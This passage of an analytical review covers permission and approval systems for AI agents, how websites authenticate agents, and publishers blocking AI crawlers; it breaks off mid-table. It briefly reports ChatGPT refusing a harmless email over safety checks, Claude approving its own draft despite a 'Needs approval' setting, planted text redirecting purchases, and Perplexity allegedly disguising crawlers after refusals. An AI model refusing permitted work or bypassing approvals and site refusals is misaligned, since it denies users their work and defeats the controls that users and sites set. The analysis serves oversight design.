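Twelve of the 21 systems are designed to spare users the work of specifying policies in detail. Eleven use formal, mathematically precise policies. Twelve enforce their policies deterministically, which Michael and Roesner take to include waiting for the user's decision. None does all three, which seems to reflect a real difficulty and not only an oversight. Precise rules take effort to write, and if an AI guesses the rules to save users that effort, the code may enforce a wrong guess.

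Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems learn from the user's decisions but offer no way to undo that learning. Commercial agents mostly do better at letting users change permissions, perhaps because, unlike prototypes, they have customers who change their minds. They do worse on enforcement. When they don't ask the user about each action, they tend to rely on an AI reviewer that the user can barely see or control.

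### Do people read the prompts?

Asking users to approve every action protects them only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most requests are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. To test more directly whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

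The drop over a session is good evidence of fatigue. The overall rate is harder to apply to real life, since the testers worked in an artificial environment and had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its new default. Its figures from real use also favor automatic review. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

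Poorly written approval prompts make it harder for users to control what an agent does to their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give them enough information. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script will do to the user's files.

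But better-worded prompts are not enough. Yan gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an assistant that handled their inbox, an airport trip and the follow-up. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including the amount of money or the recipient. Of the assistant's 18 actions, seven went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group decided on each action individually. A second had an AI reviewer that let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

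| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI reviewer refers some actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the action came up, and then they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing rules may have made them feel protected already, but this can't be confirmed from the study. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, and only the difference between this group and the first remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

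The second group may be more informative. The AI reviewer had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so an action went ahead only when a person clicked "allow". Anthropic's reviewer did much better than people partly because it could block an action itself. A reviewer that only refers actions to the user adds little protection if the user approves them.

Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly every participant let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would want. Yan counts the call as overreach because it was not part of the task, but the participants agreed to it. With a lounge pass or a look through bank transactions, it is harder to know whether participants wanted the action or just clicked through, since their own money and messages were not at stake.

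Users seem to pay attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may prefer another way of doing the work, but the difference suggests that users may think more carefully about a few questions on what the agent intends to do than about many questions on single steps.

### Predicting what a user would allow

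If people tire of prompts and rarely commit to firm rules, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu and colleagues tested this idea using data from 203 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share specific data with specific tools. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask next time. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data it did not need.

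Participants chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of requests about finance. Many withheld a child's name or a passport number even when the task required it. Older participants gave fewer permanent permissions, while people who knew and used AI more gave more. People became somewhat more cautious when the assistant requested unnecessary data, but they shared it 78% of the time if they believed it was necessary. Only 3% of participants never shared more than the task needed.

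Wu and colleagues then built a permission assistant that predicts a person's answers. It combines a language model, which uses the person's past decisions and some facts about the person, with the method behind many film recommendations, which looks for other people who decided similarly. The assistant was right 85.1% of the time. This rose to 94.4% when it answered only the requests it was most confident about, but that left about three-quarters of requests for the user to decide.

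The assistant's 85.1% accuracy compares with 69% for a program that always says yes, since people had said yes in 69% of the decisions used for the test. With no record of a person's past decisions, the assistant was right 66.9% of the time. With answers from one to four earlier queries, it was right 77.7% of the time. It therefore learns something about people's preferences quickly, but it still shared 15% of the data that people had wanted to withhold. It was also least reliable on some of the most sensitive data. For payment details, it was right only 59% of the time, mostly because it refused requests that the person would have allowed.

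The test was also easier than real life because Wu and colleagues kept only permanent answers and left out every "ask me next time", where people had not made up their minds. Yan's participants chose "ask" for four-fifths of their rules. A more serious problem is that the assistant learns to predict what people would click, which may not be good for them. Nearly everyone in the study shared too much at some point, so even a perfect predictor would share too much on their behalf.

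### Does automatic approval hand control to the operator?

An automatic reviewer usually belongs to the operator, who trains it, decides which actions count as dangerous and can change it overnight. Users who once saw every action now see only those the operator's model flags. If the operator also has a commercial interest in what the agent does, its reviewer is a poor safeguard against that interest. Researchers have mostly ignored this problem. Michael and Roesner found that only one of the 21 systems they examined treats the operator as a possible adversary.

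The operator's control can also make an agent stricter than its user wants. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that imitated the wording of an injection attack, and it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. Anthropic's reviewer similarly sets aside any user rule broad enough to let almost any program run. In both cases the operator makes the decision, though it may well be right about the danger.

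However, the control that users are losing was often weak. A person who approved 97% of prompts and missed most of the dangerous ones did little to restrain the agent. Replacing that person's approval with a reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous commands can make them safer from attacks and accidents, but it does not protect them from actions that the operator approves of and they do not.

Automation does not have to put the operator in charge, however. Wu's assistant tries to follow the user's decisions, and the email rule above works the same way whoever runs the agent, provided the operator's software applies it. Claude Code already lets users and the operator share control. Users can write rules that forbid particular commands or websites, and the software applies these rules before the AI reviewer sees the action. Users can also turn off automatic review, unless their employer has fixed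 the setting.

This answers the objection for people who write such rules. Yan's results suggest that most people won't write them, so the operator's defaults will determine much of what their agents do. For those users, it matters more that they can see what the reviewer approved, undo it where possible and switch the reviewer off. The Claude chatbot fell short of this in June, when it approved its own email draft under a setting called "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner demand, at minimum, that a product tell its users when an AI model is making or enforcing these decisions.

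## How can a website tell whom an agent acts for?

The user and the operator can set exactly what an agent may do, but an online shop the agent visits doesn't see those settings. A request for one of the shop's pages may come from a customer's agent, a competitor copying prices or a thief testing stolen cards, and these requests can look alike.

A shop can't see which customer a cloud-hosted agent is acting for. If 10,000 people use the same agent and one of them commits fraud, the shop can either tolerate it or block the agent and lose the other 9,999. When an agent runs in the user's own browser, the shop recognises the customer but may not notice the agent.

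### Why the older checks don't settle it

A site's robots.txt file sets rules for visitors by name, but visitors choose their own names, so a scraper can use the name of a well-behaved agent or pose as an ordinary browser. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that the major search engines have consistently followed the file but scrapers often ignore it. Even for agents that obey it, robots.txt cannot express some of the rules a site might want, such as an airline letting a booking assistant check seats but not pay without a person's approval.

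Network addresses are harder to fake than names. An operator can publish the addresses its agents use, and a site can check each visitor's address against the list. But Prosopo (2026), a company that sells bot detection, warns that such lists go stale. Even an accurate list would identify only the operator, not the user, and it would leave out agents that people run on their own computers or rented servers.

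Many sites try to tell people from software with CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, or by analysing click speed and mouse movements. Gradient, which has invested in companies that build browser agents, points out that these methods all test whether the visitor is human. Even a perfect test of that would make a shop turn away a customer's agent and admit a human thief. Cloudflare made this point in an April 2026 post, which sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises.

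### A signed delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents carry proof of their authority, so that a website can verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed the action.

The design builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another company, the login provider. The user first logs in to the provider and registers the agent there, although the operator's software could register it automatically. The user then issues a delegation token, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do, such as spend less than $50 at one shop within one hour. The agent ends up with three tokens.

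| Token | What it establishes | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | Which person is behind the request | Customer's account at the login provider |
| Agent ID token | Which agent is making the request | One particular agent and its operator |
| Delegation token | What the person allowed | Purchases at shop 2, under $50 in total, from 14:00 to 15:00 |

The delegation token also contains a hash of each of the other two tokens. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. The hashes tie the three tokens together, so a thief can't attach this customer's delegation to another agent.

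When the agent places an order, the shop checks the following in order:

1. The request comes from the agent named in the agent ID token.
2. Both ID tokens are genuine, and the shop trusts the provider behind them.
3. The user signed the delegation, and its hashes match the two ID tokens.
4. The delegation is for this shop.
5. The hour has not run out, and the user has not revoked the delegation.
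6. The delegation covers purchases, and the total stays under $50.
7. The order passes the shop's own rules.

The order of the checks roughly follows Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and businesses. He adds that a service should ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible, and send them a receipt so they can challenge what the agent did.

The sixth check requires the shop to keep a running total, because two orders of $30 would each pass on their own. If the agent has already spent *S*, the shop accepts a new order of price *p* at time *t* only if

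14:00 ≤ *t* < 15:00 and *S* + *p* < $50.

| Order | Time | Already spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, $42 | 14:20 | $0 | accepted |
| Case, $12 | 14:30 | $42 | refused, because the total would be $54 |
| Cable, $6 | 14:50 | $42 | accepted |
| Sticker, $1 | 15:05 | $48 | refused, because the hour is over |

A single shop can track how much an agent spends there, but enforcing a $50 limit across five shops would require someone who sees all the purchases, such as the card company.

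South and colleagues contrast this with giving an agent a card number and telling it to stick to a budget, which works only if the model follows the instruction. With the token, the shop enforces the limit. But the checks don't verify that the agent is buying the right item. If planted text causes the agent to order a different $42 item, the order passes every check, and the customer loses $42 rather than whatever was on the card.

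To protect against stolen tokens, Silverlock's design for agents inside companies uses an existing standard that ties the token to a secret key in the harness, so a thief needs both. He notes that the proof this standard requires covers the web address of a request but not its contents. A shop therefore can't rely on it to show that nobody changed the quantity in an order. He also warns that existing standards handle one step of delegation better than several. If a shopping agent hands part of the errand to a second agent, the token can record both, but the shop may find it harder to work out whose authority it is relying on.

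Signed delegations have a further weakness when the agent is cloud-hosted. Most customers would never handle a signing key, so the operator's software might hold it for them. The operator could then sign a delegation that the customer never approved, so the shop would be relying on the operator's word.

The proposal is nearly two years old, and shops have begun to offer simpler versions of it. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) describes "Agent Profiles", which Walmart announced in October. Customers will be able to approve each purchase or let the agent buy on its own below a limit they set.

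### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth, a method already in use, lets a website check which operator an agent's request comes from. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. According to Cloudflare, the request also includes the location of the published key and the signature's expiry time.

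Castle, a security company, published a request that OpenAI's agent signed in August 2025. The signature was valid for one hour and covered the site's address and the page, so someone who copied it could not use it elsewhere.

According to Lee's *The age of agents*, the first agents that Cloudflare recognised in this way were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and two services that host browsers for other companies' agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard have both built shopping systems on the method. The specification comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

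A signature identifies the operator, but not the user or the purpose. Prosopo points out that a signed agent can still copy a shop's whole catalogue or serve a user with bad intentions. Prosopo would lose business if signatures were enough, but Cloudflare also says in its documentation that a site may trust an operator without trusting everyone who uses its agent. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the user with the request.

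Signing is also voluntary, but an agent that doesn't identify itself can sometimes still be recognised. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a paper for the body that maintains the web's main standards, cites figures from the firm HUMAN Security that attribute 47.6% of agent traffic in June 2026 to Comet. Perplexity had declined to identify Comet's assistant to Amazon, but HUMAN Security evidently recognised it.

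### Telling agents the rules

Websites can also make it easier for honest agents to follow the rules. Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which a site would publish much as it publishes robots.txt. The file can contain precise rules about parts of a page, such as "click this button at most ten times an hour" or "ask a person before following links". It can also contain instructions in ordinary language, such as to add "_bot" to the username when creating an account, or not to send direct messages to users. If the site's operator would prefer agents to use a programming interface, the file can point them to one.

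The file doesn't identify anyone, and a dishonest agent can ignore it. Marro and colleagues hope that sites will welcome agents that follow the rules and concentrate on blocking the rest. They expect the file to appeal more to shops, booking services and research archives than to sites that depend on advertising. They also suspect that many agents would comply if they had the chance. That seems plausible for large operators with a reputation to protect, but in January 2026 it was a guess about a proposal. A site would still need some way to recognise agents that break the rules.

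The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, gives agents a standard way to find and call tools that other companies provide, without using web pages. Early in 2025, South and colleagues criticised it for offering only optional access controls and no broader system of identity. MCP's authorisation layer now uses OAuth, so a shop could require a token before it lets an agent call a "buy" tool. But according to Silverlock, the layer has no rules for individual tools or for the details of a call. In the $50 example, MCP could carry the token to the shop, but the shop would have to write the code that enforces the limit.

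Developers use MCP widely, and Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* reports that it was rewritten in 2026. But Le Hegaret thinks MCP is unlikely ever to reach as many services as the web does. He writes that companies keep relying on their websites because browsers already handle logins and give a person somewhere to step in, although in 2025 people commonly expected agents to bypass the browser. If he is right, most small shops will have to deal with agents on ordinary web pages, where MCP's authorisation doesn't apply.

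### Cloudflare's proposal

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare published *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, a paper about cloud-hosted agents such as Muse and dots. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the paper lists 14 problems that agents create and argues that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them. For example, a customer disputes an order that an agent placed, or an agent reads an article without anyone seeing the adverts.

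Its main rule, the Intermediation Principle, holds that the business relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". If a shop could recognise a loyal customer or ban an abusive one who visited in person, it should be able to do the same when that customer sends an agent. The site should also be able to hold the agent and its operator to account, because an agent can do things no person could, such as work around the clock.

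The principle is attractive, but how it applies depends on what counts as the existing relationship. A shop knows which customer an account belongs to, but a newspaper often doesn't know who is reading a free article. If agents had to identify their users there, the newspaper would learn more than it did before.

Cloudflare sets out a four-level scale of user identity, and sites need different amounts of information for different tasks. Someone checking a price can remain unknown. A site that wants to stop one person from abusing a free trial needs to recognise that person, but doesn't need their name. A bank moving money needs to know exactly who the customer is.

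For the middle case, Cloudflare offers a hashed user ID. The site receives a code in place of the user's name and can block that code without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. In the earlier example, the shop could use this ID to refuse one fraudster and keep 9,999 customers.

The privacy of an ID like this depends on how somebody computes it. Let *H* be the hash function, *u* the user's account and *k* a secret that only the operator holds. If the operator computes

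ID = *H*(*k*, *u*),

every site receives the same code for the same person, and two sites can match their records. If it also includes the site *s*,

ID = *H*(*k*, *u*, *s*),

each site receives a different code. A shop can still ban a returning fraudster, but the shop and a pharmacy can't use their codes to discover that they share a customer. Without the secret *k*, a site could hash a list of known email addresses and look for matches.

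Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which plans to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Cloudflare did not name the members, so it is hard to judge whom the coalition represents.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, since websites are its customers and it supplies the controls it recommends. Its *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) presented tools for seeing and managing personal agents one day before the paper appeared. The new controls also let customers block some agents only on pages that carry adverts. Customers already had separate settings for search, agents and AI training, so a site can block training crawlers without blocking agents.

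The paper argues that sites can't simply block intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo notes that it gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date by which agents will be the majority. Le Hegaret cites Cloudflare's own estimate that AI agents were making over 18 times as many requests a day in September 2026 as a year earlier, but their share of traffic could still be small if it started small. On the network of DataDome, another security firm, AI of all kinds made up 1.7% of requests in June. Ruishu, a Chinese firm, put agent-driven traffic at 8–12%. These two shares come from different networks and aren't directly comparable, but both are far below half. For now, many sites can still block agents and keep most of their traffic. This weakens Cloudflare's claim that sites have no choice, but it also makes a workable alternative to blocking more valuable to users.

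### A standard from Meta, Walmart and Stripe

A month earlier, another group had announced the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how agents that work for individuals should deal with businesses. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists eight companies behind it: Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, leads the work. Its co-founder Bret Taylor says the protocol will let businesses tell agents from human visitors and follow what the agents do, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*.

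Meta's support matters because it runs Muse, and Walmart's because it is a shop that wants agents as customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined at the launch, even though Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board. Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify were already taking part in a rival protocol run by Visa. All eight members are companies, and none of them represents users.

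If the standards stay separate, a small shop may have to support several of them or choose which agents to serve. AI companies appear to see this risk, and in late November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rivals were working together on common protocols. The many projects may also overlap less than they appear to. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between those two bodies than one might expect.

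### Anonymous reading and trusted agents

The main objection to identifying an agent's user is that it could end anonymous reading on the web. People can now open most public pages without giving a name, although advertisers track many of these readers. If sites admitted only agents with identified users, people who read through an agent would lose that freedom.

Agents could also reveal more than browsers do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent passes on its instructions to prove its authority, the airline might learn all the reasons behind the request, which it wouldn't learn from seeing the person browse flights. An identifier shared between sites would let other companies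 add what they know about the person. Flanagan still sees reasons to identify agents in some cases, such as working out who should pay when one exceeds its budget.

The other part of the objection is that if many sites admit only listed agents, the companies that keep the lists will have the power to decide which agents people can usefully choose. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an operator that wants to join Cloudflare's list of recognised agents has to apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents from the list if their traffic goes quiet. These rules make sense as quality control, but a person who runs OpenClaw for their own errands will never produce much traffic.

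Defenders of identification have a good reply to the privacy objection. As Flanagan herself points out, an agent can prove that it has permission without naming the person who gave it. South and colleagues describe credentials that let a user disclose only the facts a site needs. A wine shop, for instance, could learn that the buyer is an adult without learning the date of birth. Such credentials also don't always need a login provider to check them. This helps protect privacy because a provider that checks every visit could record where the user's agent goes.

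Sites can limit anonymous visitors too. Plushcap summarises Cloudflare's work on anonymous credentials, which the IETF is developing for this purpose. An issuer might give each user 100 digital tokens a day, and a site might ask for one token per page. Cryptography would let the site check that a token is genuine and unused without learning who received it. An ordinary reader would not notice the limit, but someone trying to copy the whole site would soon run out of tokens.

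This works less well after something has gone wrong. A site can't ban a visitor it can't recognise, so for accounts and payments it needs at least a code like the hashed user ID. But in HUMAN Security's figures for June, 79% of agent visits were to product and search pages and only 2.3% to checkout and payment pages. Requiring every agent to identify its user would therefore expose many people who are only browsing in order to identify a few buyers, most of whom have to give the shop a delivery address anyway.

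The reply does much less to address the power of a few firms. In its April post, Cloudflare argued that a system for limiting visitors can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Today's web is largely decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return with a new identity. Anonymous tokens add accountability, but only if sites trust whoever issues them. A person who runs their own agent could issue their own tokens, but a site would have no reason to believe that they had issued only 100.

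Cloudflare accepts that anyone should be able to build their own browser and still use the web, and says that a design that depends on approval from particular manufacturers would have failed. Several competing issuers would help, as would a public body that certified agents, but sites would still choose whose tokens to accept. The user of a home-made agent would need an issuer willing to vouch for them and a site that accepts that issuer's tokens.

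## Who decides which public pages an agent can read?

An agent that can prove who sent it still has to find a page before it can get access. Reading a news article or a product review involves no purchase and usually no account, but search companies, publishers and network security firms can each keep the page from the agent without consulting the user.

### From a question to a page

Suppose a user asks an agent whether the local hospital is closing its maternity ward. The agent first queries a search index, which returns a ranked list of pages with short extracts. If the local paper's report isn't in the index, the agent never requests it. The agent requests a few of the listed pages, and each publisher's server, or the firm that screens its visitors, returns the page or an error.

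Few companies own a large web index. Google and Microsoft use theirs for their own assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity run their own search crawlers, and smaller operators often buy results from another company. Google is far ahead among human searchers. Cloudflare (2025) traced nearly 90% of that year's visits from search engines to Google and 3.1% to Bing.

Website owners helped give the major search engines an advantage. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that sites' robots.txt files favoured those search engines. A newcomer that obeyed the files could index less of the web.

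For years, companies without a search index could pay to use Microsoft's through the Bing Search APIs. Microsoft closed the APIs in August 2025, removing one way for independent agents to search a large index, and pointed customers to a service that passes Bing results to AI models inside Microsoft's cloud. Independent agents can also get results from companies such as SerpApi, which copy Google's results pages and sell the data. That option came under threat in December 2025, when Google sued SerpApi, accusing it of bypassing the technical protections on those pages.

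New indexes may reduce this dependence. *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) uses Cloudflare's traffic data, in which crawling for search rose from 2.6% of AI-bot requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in November. ShapBot, whose owner Parallel Web Systems sells web access to software developers, was not listed in January and made 6.5% of the requests in November.

But a new index can contain only what publishers let its crawler read. In November, websites returned errors for 32.1% of requests from Anthropic's search crawler and 35.7% of those from Perplexity's, compared with 10.9% for Google's. ShapBot had the lowest error rate, at 4.6%, so new crawlers don't always get more errors than established ones.

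### Training, searching and reading on request

AI companies fetch pages for three reasons, and OpenAI has a separate bot for each. GPTBot collects text for training models. OAI-SearchBot builds the index for ChatGPT's search. ChatGPT-User opens a page because somebody has just asked ChatGPT a question.

Training accounts for far more traffic than users' questions do. At its peak in 2025, training traffic on Cloudflare's network was 32 times the traffic from user-requested fetches. In November 2026, according to Elbeyoglu, training made up 41.5% of AI-bot requests and user-requested fetches made up 3.6%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Part of this drop is probably real, since user-requested fetches grew more than 21-fold during 2025. But the 2026 figure is a monthly average rather than a peak, and Cloudflare has revised its categories since the 2025 figure.

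A publisher can treat OpenAI's three bots differently, but a broad rule applies to all of them. The table shows how three possible rules on a newspaper's site would affect these bots, assuming the site can enforce them.

| The newspaper's rule | GPTBot (training) | OAI-SearchBot (search) | ChatGPT-User (a user's question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar GPTBot by name | barred | admitted | admitted |
| Bar every bot except Google's | barred | barred | barred |
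| Bar training bots and agents from pages with adverts | barred from those pages | admitted | barred from those pages |

Under the last rule, ChatGPT could find the hospital story in its index but could not open the article to check the closing date. If the newspaper admitted only Google's bots, ChatGPT might not find the story at all.

Fetches for users fail more often than training crawls. On 30 November 2026, 959 of 4,468 robots.txt files from leading websites barred GPTBot, a training crawler, from at least part of the site. Only 398 barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users. Yet 61.9% of ChatGPT-User's requests that month ended in an error, compared with 23.1% of GPTBot's. Some of those errors are missing pages, because a user or a model can supply an address that doesn't exist. The data also don't identify who sent each refusal. But some users are probably hitting blocks that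 site owners meant for training crawlers.

### Blocklists, allowlists and defaults

*Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a January 2026 count by BuzzStream, a digital PR company, covering almost 100 leading British and American news sites. In their robots.txt files, 79% barred at least one training bot, and 71% barred at least one bot that fetches pages for searches or users' questions. Many sites barred some AI bots but not others. Of the 50 biggest, 32 allowed Perplexity's bot for user requests and 24 allowed ChatGPT-User, while 34% barred every AI bot in the count.

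News sites are unusual in how often they block crawlers. Among all Cloudflare sites, 17% block AI training and under 1% block search, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*.

A blocklist works only against bots that the publisher can name. People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, switched to an allowlist, which bars every bot except those it has approved. According to Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, the switch increased the number of blocked user agents (the names that bots give) from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. Most of the additional names probably belong to obscure bots, so blocked traffic may have risen much less. But an allowlist also bars any agent the publisher has never heard of, including one that a reader built at home.

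Reuters and Time adopted allowlists in May 2026. Reuters approves bots that pay, send readers back, help keep the site running or support its income. Its robots.txt file allows crawlers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and OpenAI, and bars other bots, including those from Anthropic and Perplexity, from most of the site. A reader's access to Reuters can therefore depend on which company's agent they use.

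Sometimes the network firm decides. Cloudflare, which serves over 20% of web domains, began blocking training crawlers on new domains by default in July 2025. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that from 15 September 2026 new domains would also block agents by default, but only on pages with adverts. They reason that an advert shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Owners can change the setting, but those who never look at it will block readers' agents without having decided to.

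Many owners might have chosen to block AI crawlers themselves. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. When the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers. But the artists worried mainly about training, so their answers support a default against training crawlers more than one against agents.

### Why Google is harder to refuse

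Google, Microsoft and Apple each use one crawler for both search and AI training. The software developer Simon Willison calls this deeply unfair on Google's part, because a site can't refuse training without also refusing search. Google does let a site keep its pages from Gemini, its chatbot, through a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended, but it may still use them in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A site can prevent that only by blocking Googlebot, Google's crawler, which would also remove the site from Google search. Only 15 of the 4,468 robots.txt files blocked Googlebot.

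In July 2026 Cloudflare said that sites which blocked training would soon block Googlebot too, unless their owners objected, but it dropped the plan in September. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting that lets a site refuse training while Google, Apple and Microsoft continue to crawl it for search. These three companies still receive the page, and the site has to trust them not to train on it. Microsoft plans to honour the setting only from early 2027. Cloudflare blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI outright.

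This gives Google an advantage in building agents as well as in search. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimate in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google has access to about twice as much information as other leading AI companies. They work for Cloudflare, which wants Google to split its crawler in two, but Googlebot's low error rate also suggests that Google has greater access.

A new UK conduct requirement obliges Google to let websites opt out of its AI search features, according to Search Engine Journal. Publishers can therefore refuse AI Overviews without giving up ordinary search results, which Google-Extended does not let them do. The requirement gives this choice to publishers, not readers, and applies only to Google.

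### What publishers lose and what readers lose

Publishers' strongest complaint is about money. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of Google users. When the results included an AI summary, users clicked an ordinary link 8% of the time, about half as often as when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. When an agent reads an article for its user, the publisher likewise loses a visit from that user, along with any advertising income or subscription the visit might have brought.

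Publishers often support this case by comparing how many pages an AI company crawls with how many visitors it sends back. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* counted 38,000 pages crawled for each visitor Anthropic sent back in July 2025, and by November 2026 the ratio was 486 to one. Google's was 3.7 to one. These ratios mix training crawls with everything else, so they are weak evidence of how often a page fetched for one user leads to a visit. They also leave out visitors whose browsers don't report where they came from.

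Bots also cost money to serve. Conroy reports that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots re-fetches unchanged pages. This is a good argument for limiting bulk crawlers, but a weaker one for refusing ChatGPT-User, which made only 1.0% of AI-bot requests in November.

Publishers object when an AI answer garbles their reporting or uses it without credit. Blocking agents may not help, because an agent can get the same story from a site that has rewritten it. McKay and Spina (2026) write in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that sites that block AI crawlers are less likely to get a link in Google's AI Overviews, even when Google can still use their content.

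Blocks can prevent readers from using AI tools to read pages that they are free to open themselves. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* describes an AI tool that its author uses to compare each draft with its source articles. The tool refuses to read stories from *The New York Times* or NBC News, even though the author can open them all and is not using them to train AI. The author suspects that publishers' lawsuits are the reason. If so, the refusal may come from a company behind the tool rather than from the publishers.

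Techdirt also warns that if sites can refuse any program that reads for a person, they could refuse the screen readers that blind people use. Archives have already lost access. Reddit said it would block the Internet Archive's crawler because it feared that AI companies were getting Reddit's content from the archive.

Paywalled articles are a harder case. A subscriber has paid to read them, and an agent in the subscriber's own browser can usually open them. Unless the user gives it the login, a cloud-hosted agent looks to the publisher like a bot without a subscription.

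### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers" to access websites that had refused it. Cloudflare had bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all bots in their robots.txt files. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed descriptions of their content. Perplexity replied that it had fetched pages to answer users' questions and that this was not crawling.

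The test partly supports both companies. No search engine had indexed the sites, so Perplexity probably fetched the pages only when Cloudflare asked about them, as it would for any user. But it fetched them despite an explicit instruction in robots.txt not to.

Techdirt sides with Perplexity, arguing that robots.txt should govern bulk crawling, not fetching a page to answer one person's question. AI companies have no common rule on this. ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt in tests by Liu and colleagues, but Meta did not promise that its equivalent bot would.

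But Techdirt's argument doesn't address the charge of disguise. Someone can believe that sites should admit readers' agents and still object to an agent that hides what it is after a site has refused it. Hiding this way gives websites more reason to treat every unfamiliar visitor as a scraper, which hurts agents that identify themselves.

### Does blocking cost publishers readers?

Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large news publishers, 24 of which barred AI bots in robots.txt at some point, mostly in the second half of 2023. Comparing each publisher's traffic before and after would be misleading, because news traffic was falling anyway. They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at publishers that had not blocked:

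effect = (*B*₁ − *B*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀).

Here *B* is the average logarithm of weekly visits for publishers that blocked, and *N* is the same average for those that had not. The subscript 0 marks the week before the block, and 1 marks a week after it. Suppose weekly visits fall from 10 million to 9 million at a newspaper that blocked, and from 10 million to 9.7 million at a similar newspaper that had not. The logarithms change by −0.105 and −0.030, so the estimated effect is −0.075, or a loss of about 7%.

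That is close to what Zhao and Berman found over the first six weeks, in three separate sets of data.

| Source of traffic data | Estimated effect of blocking | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
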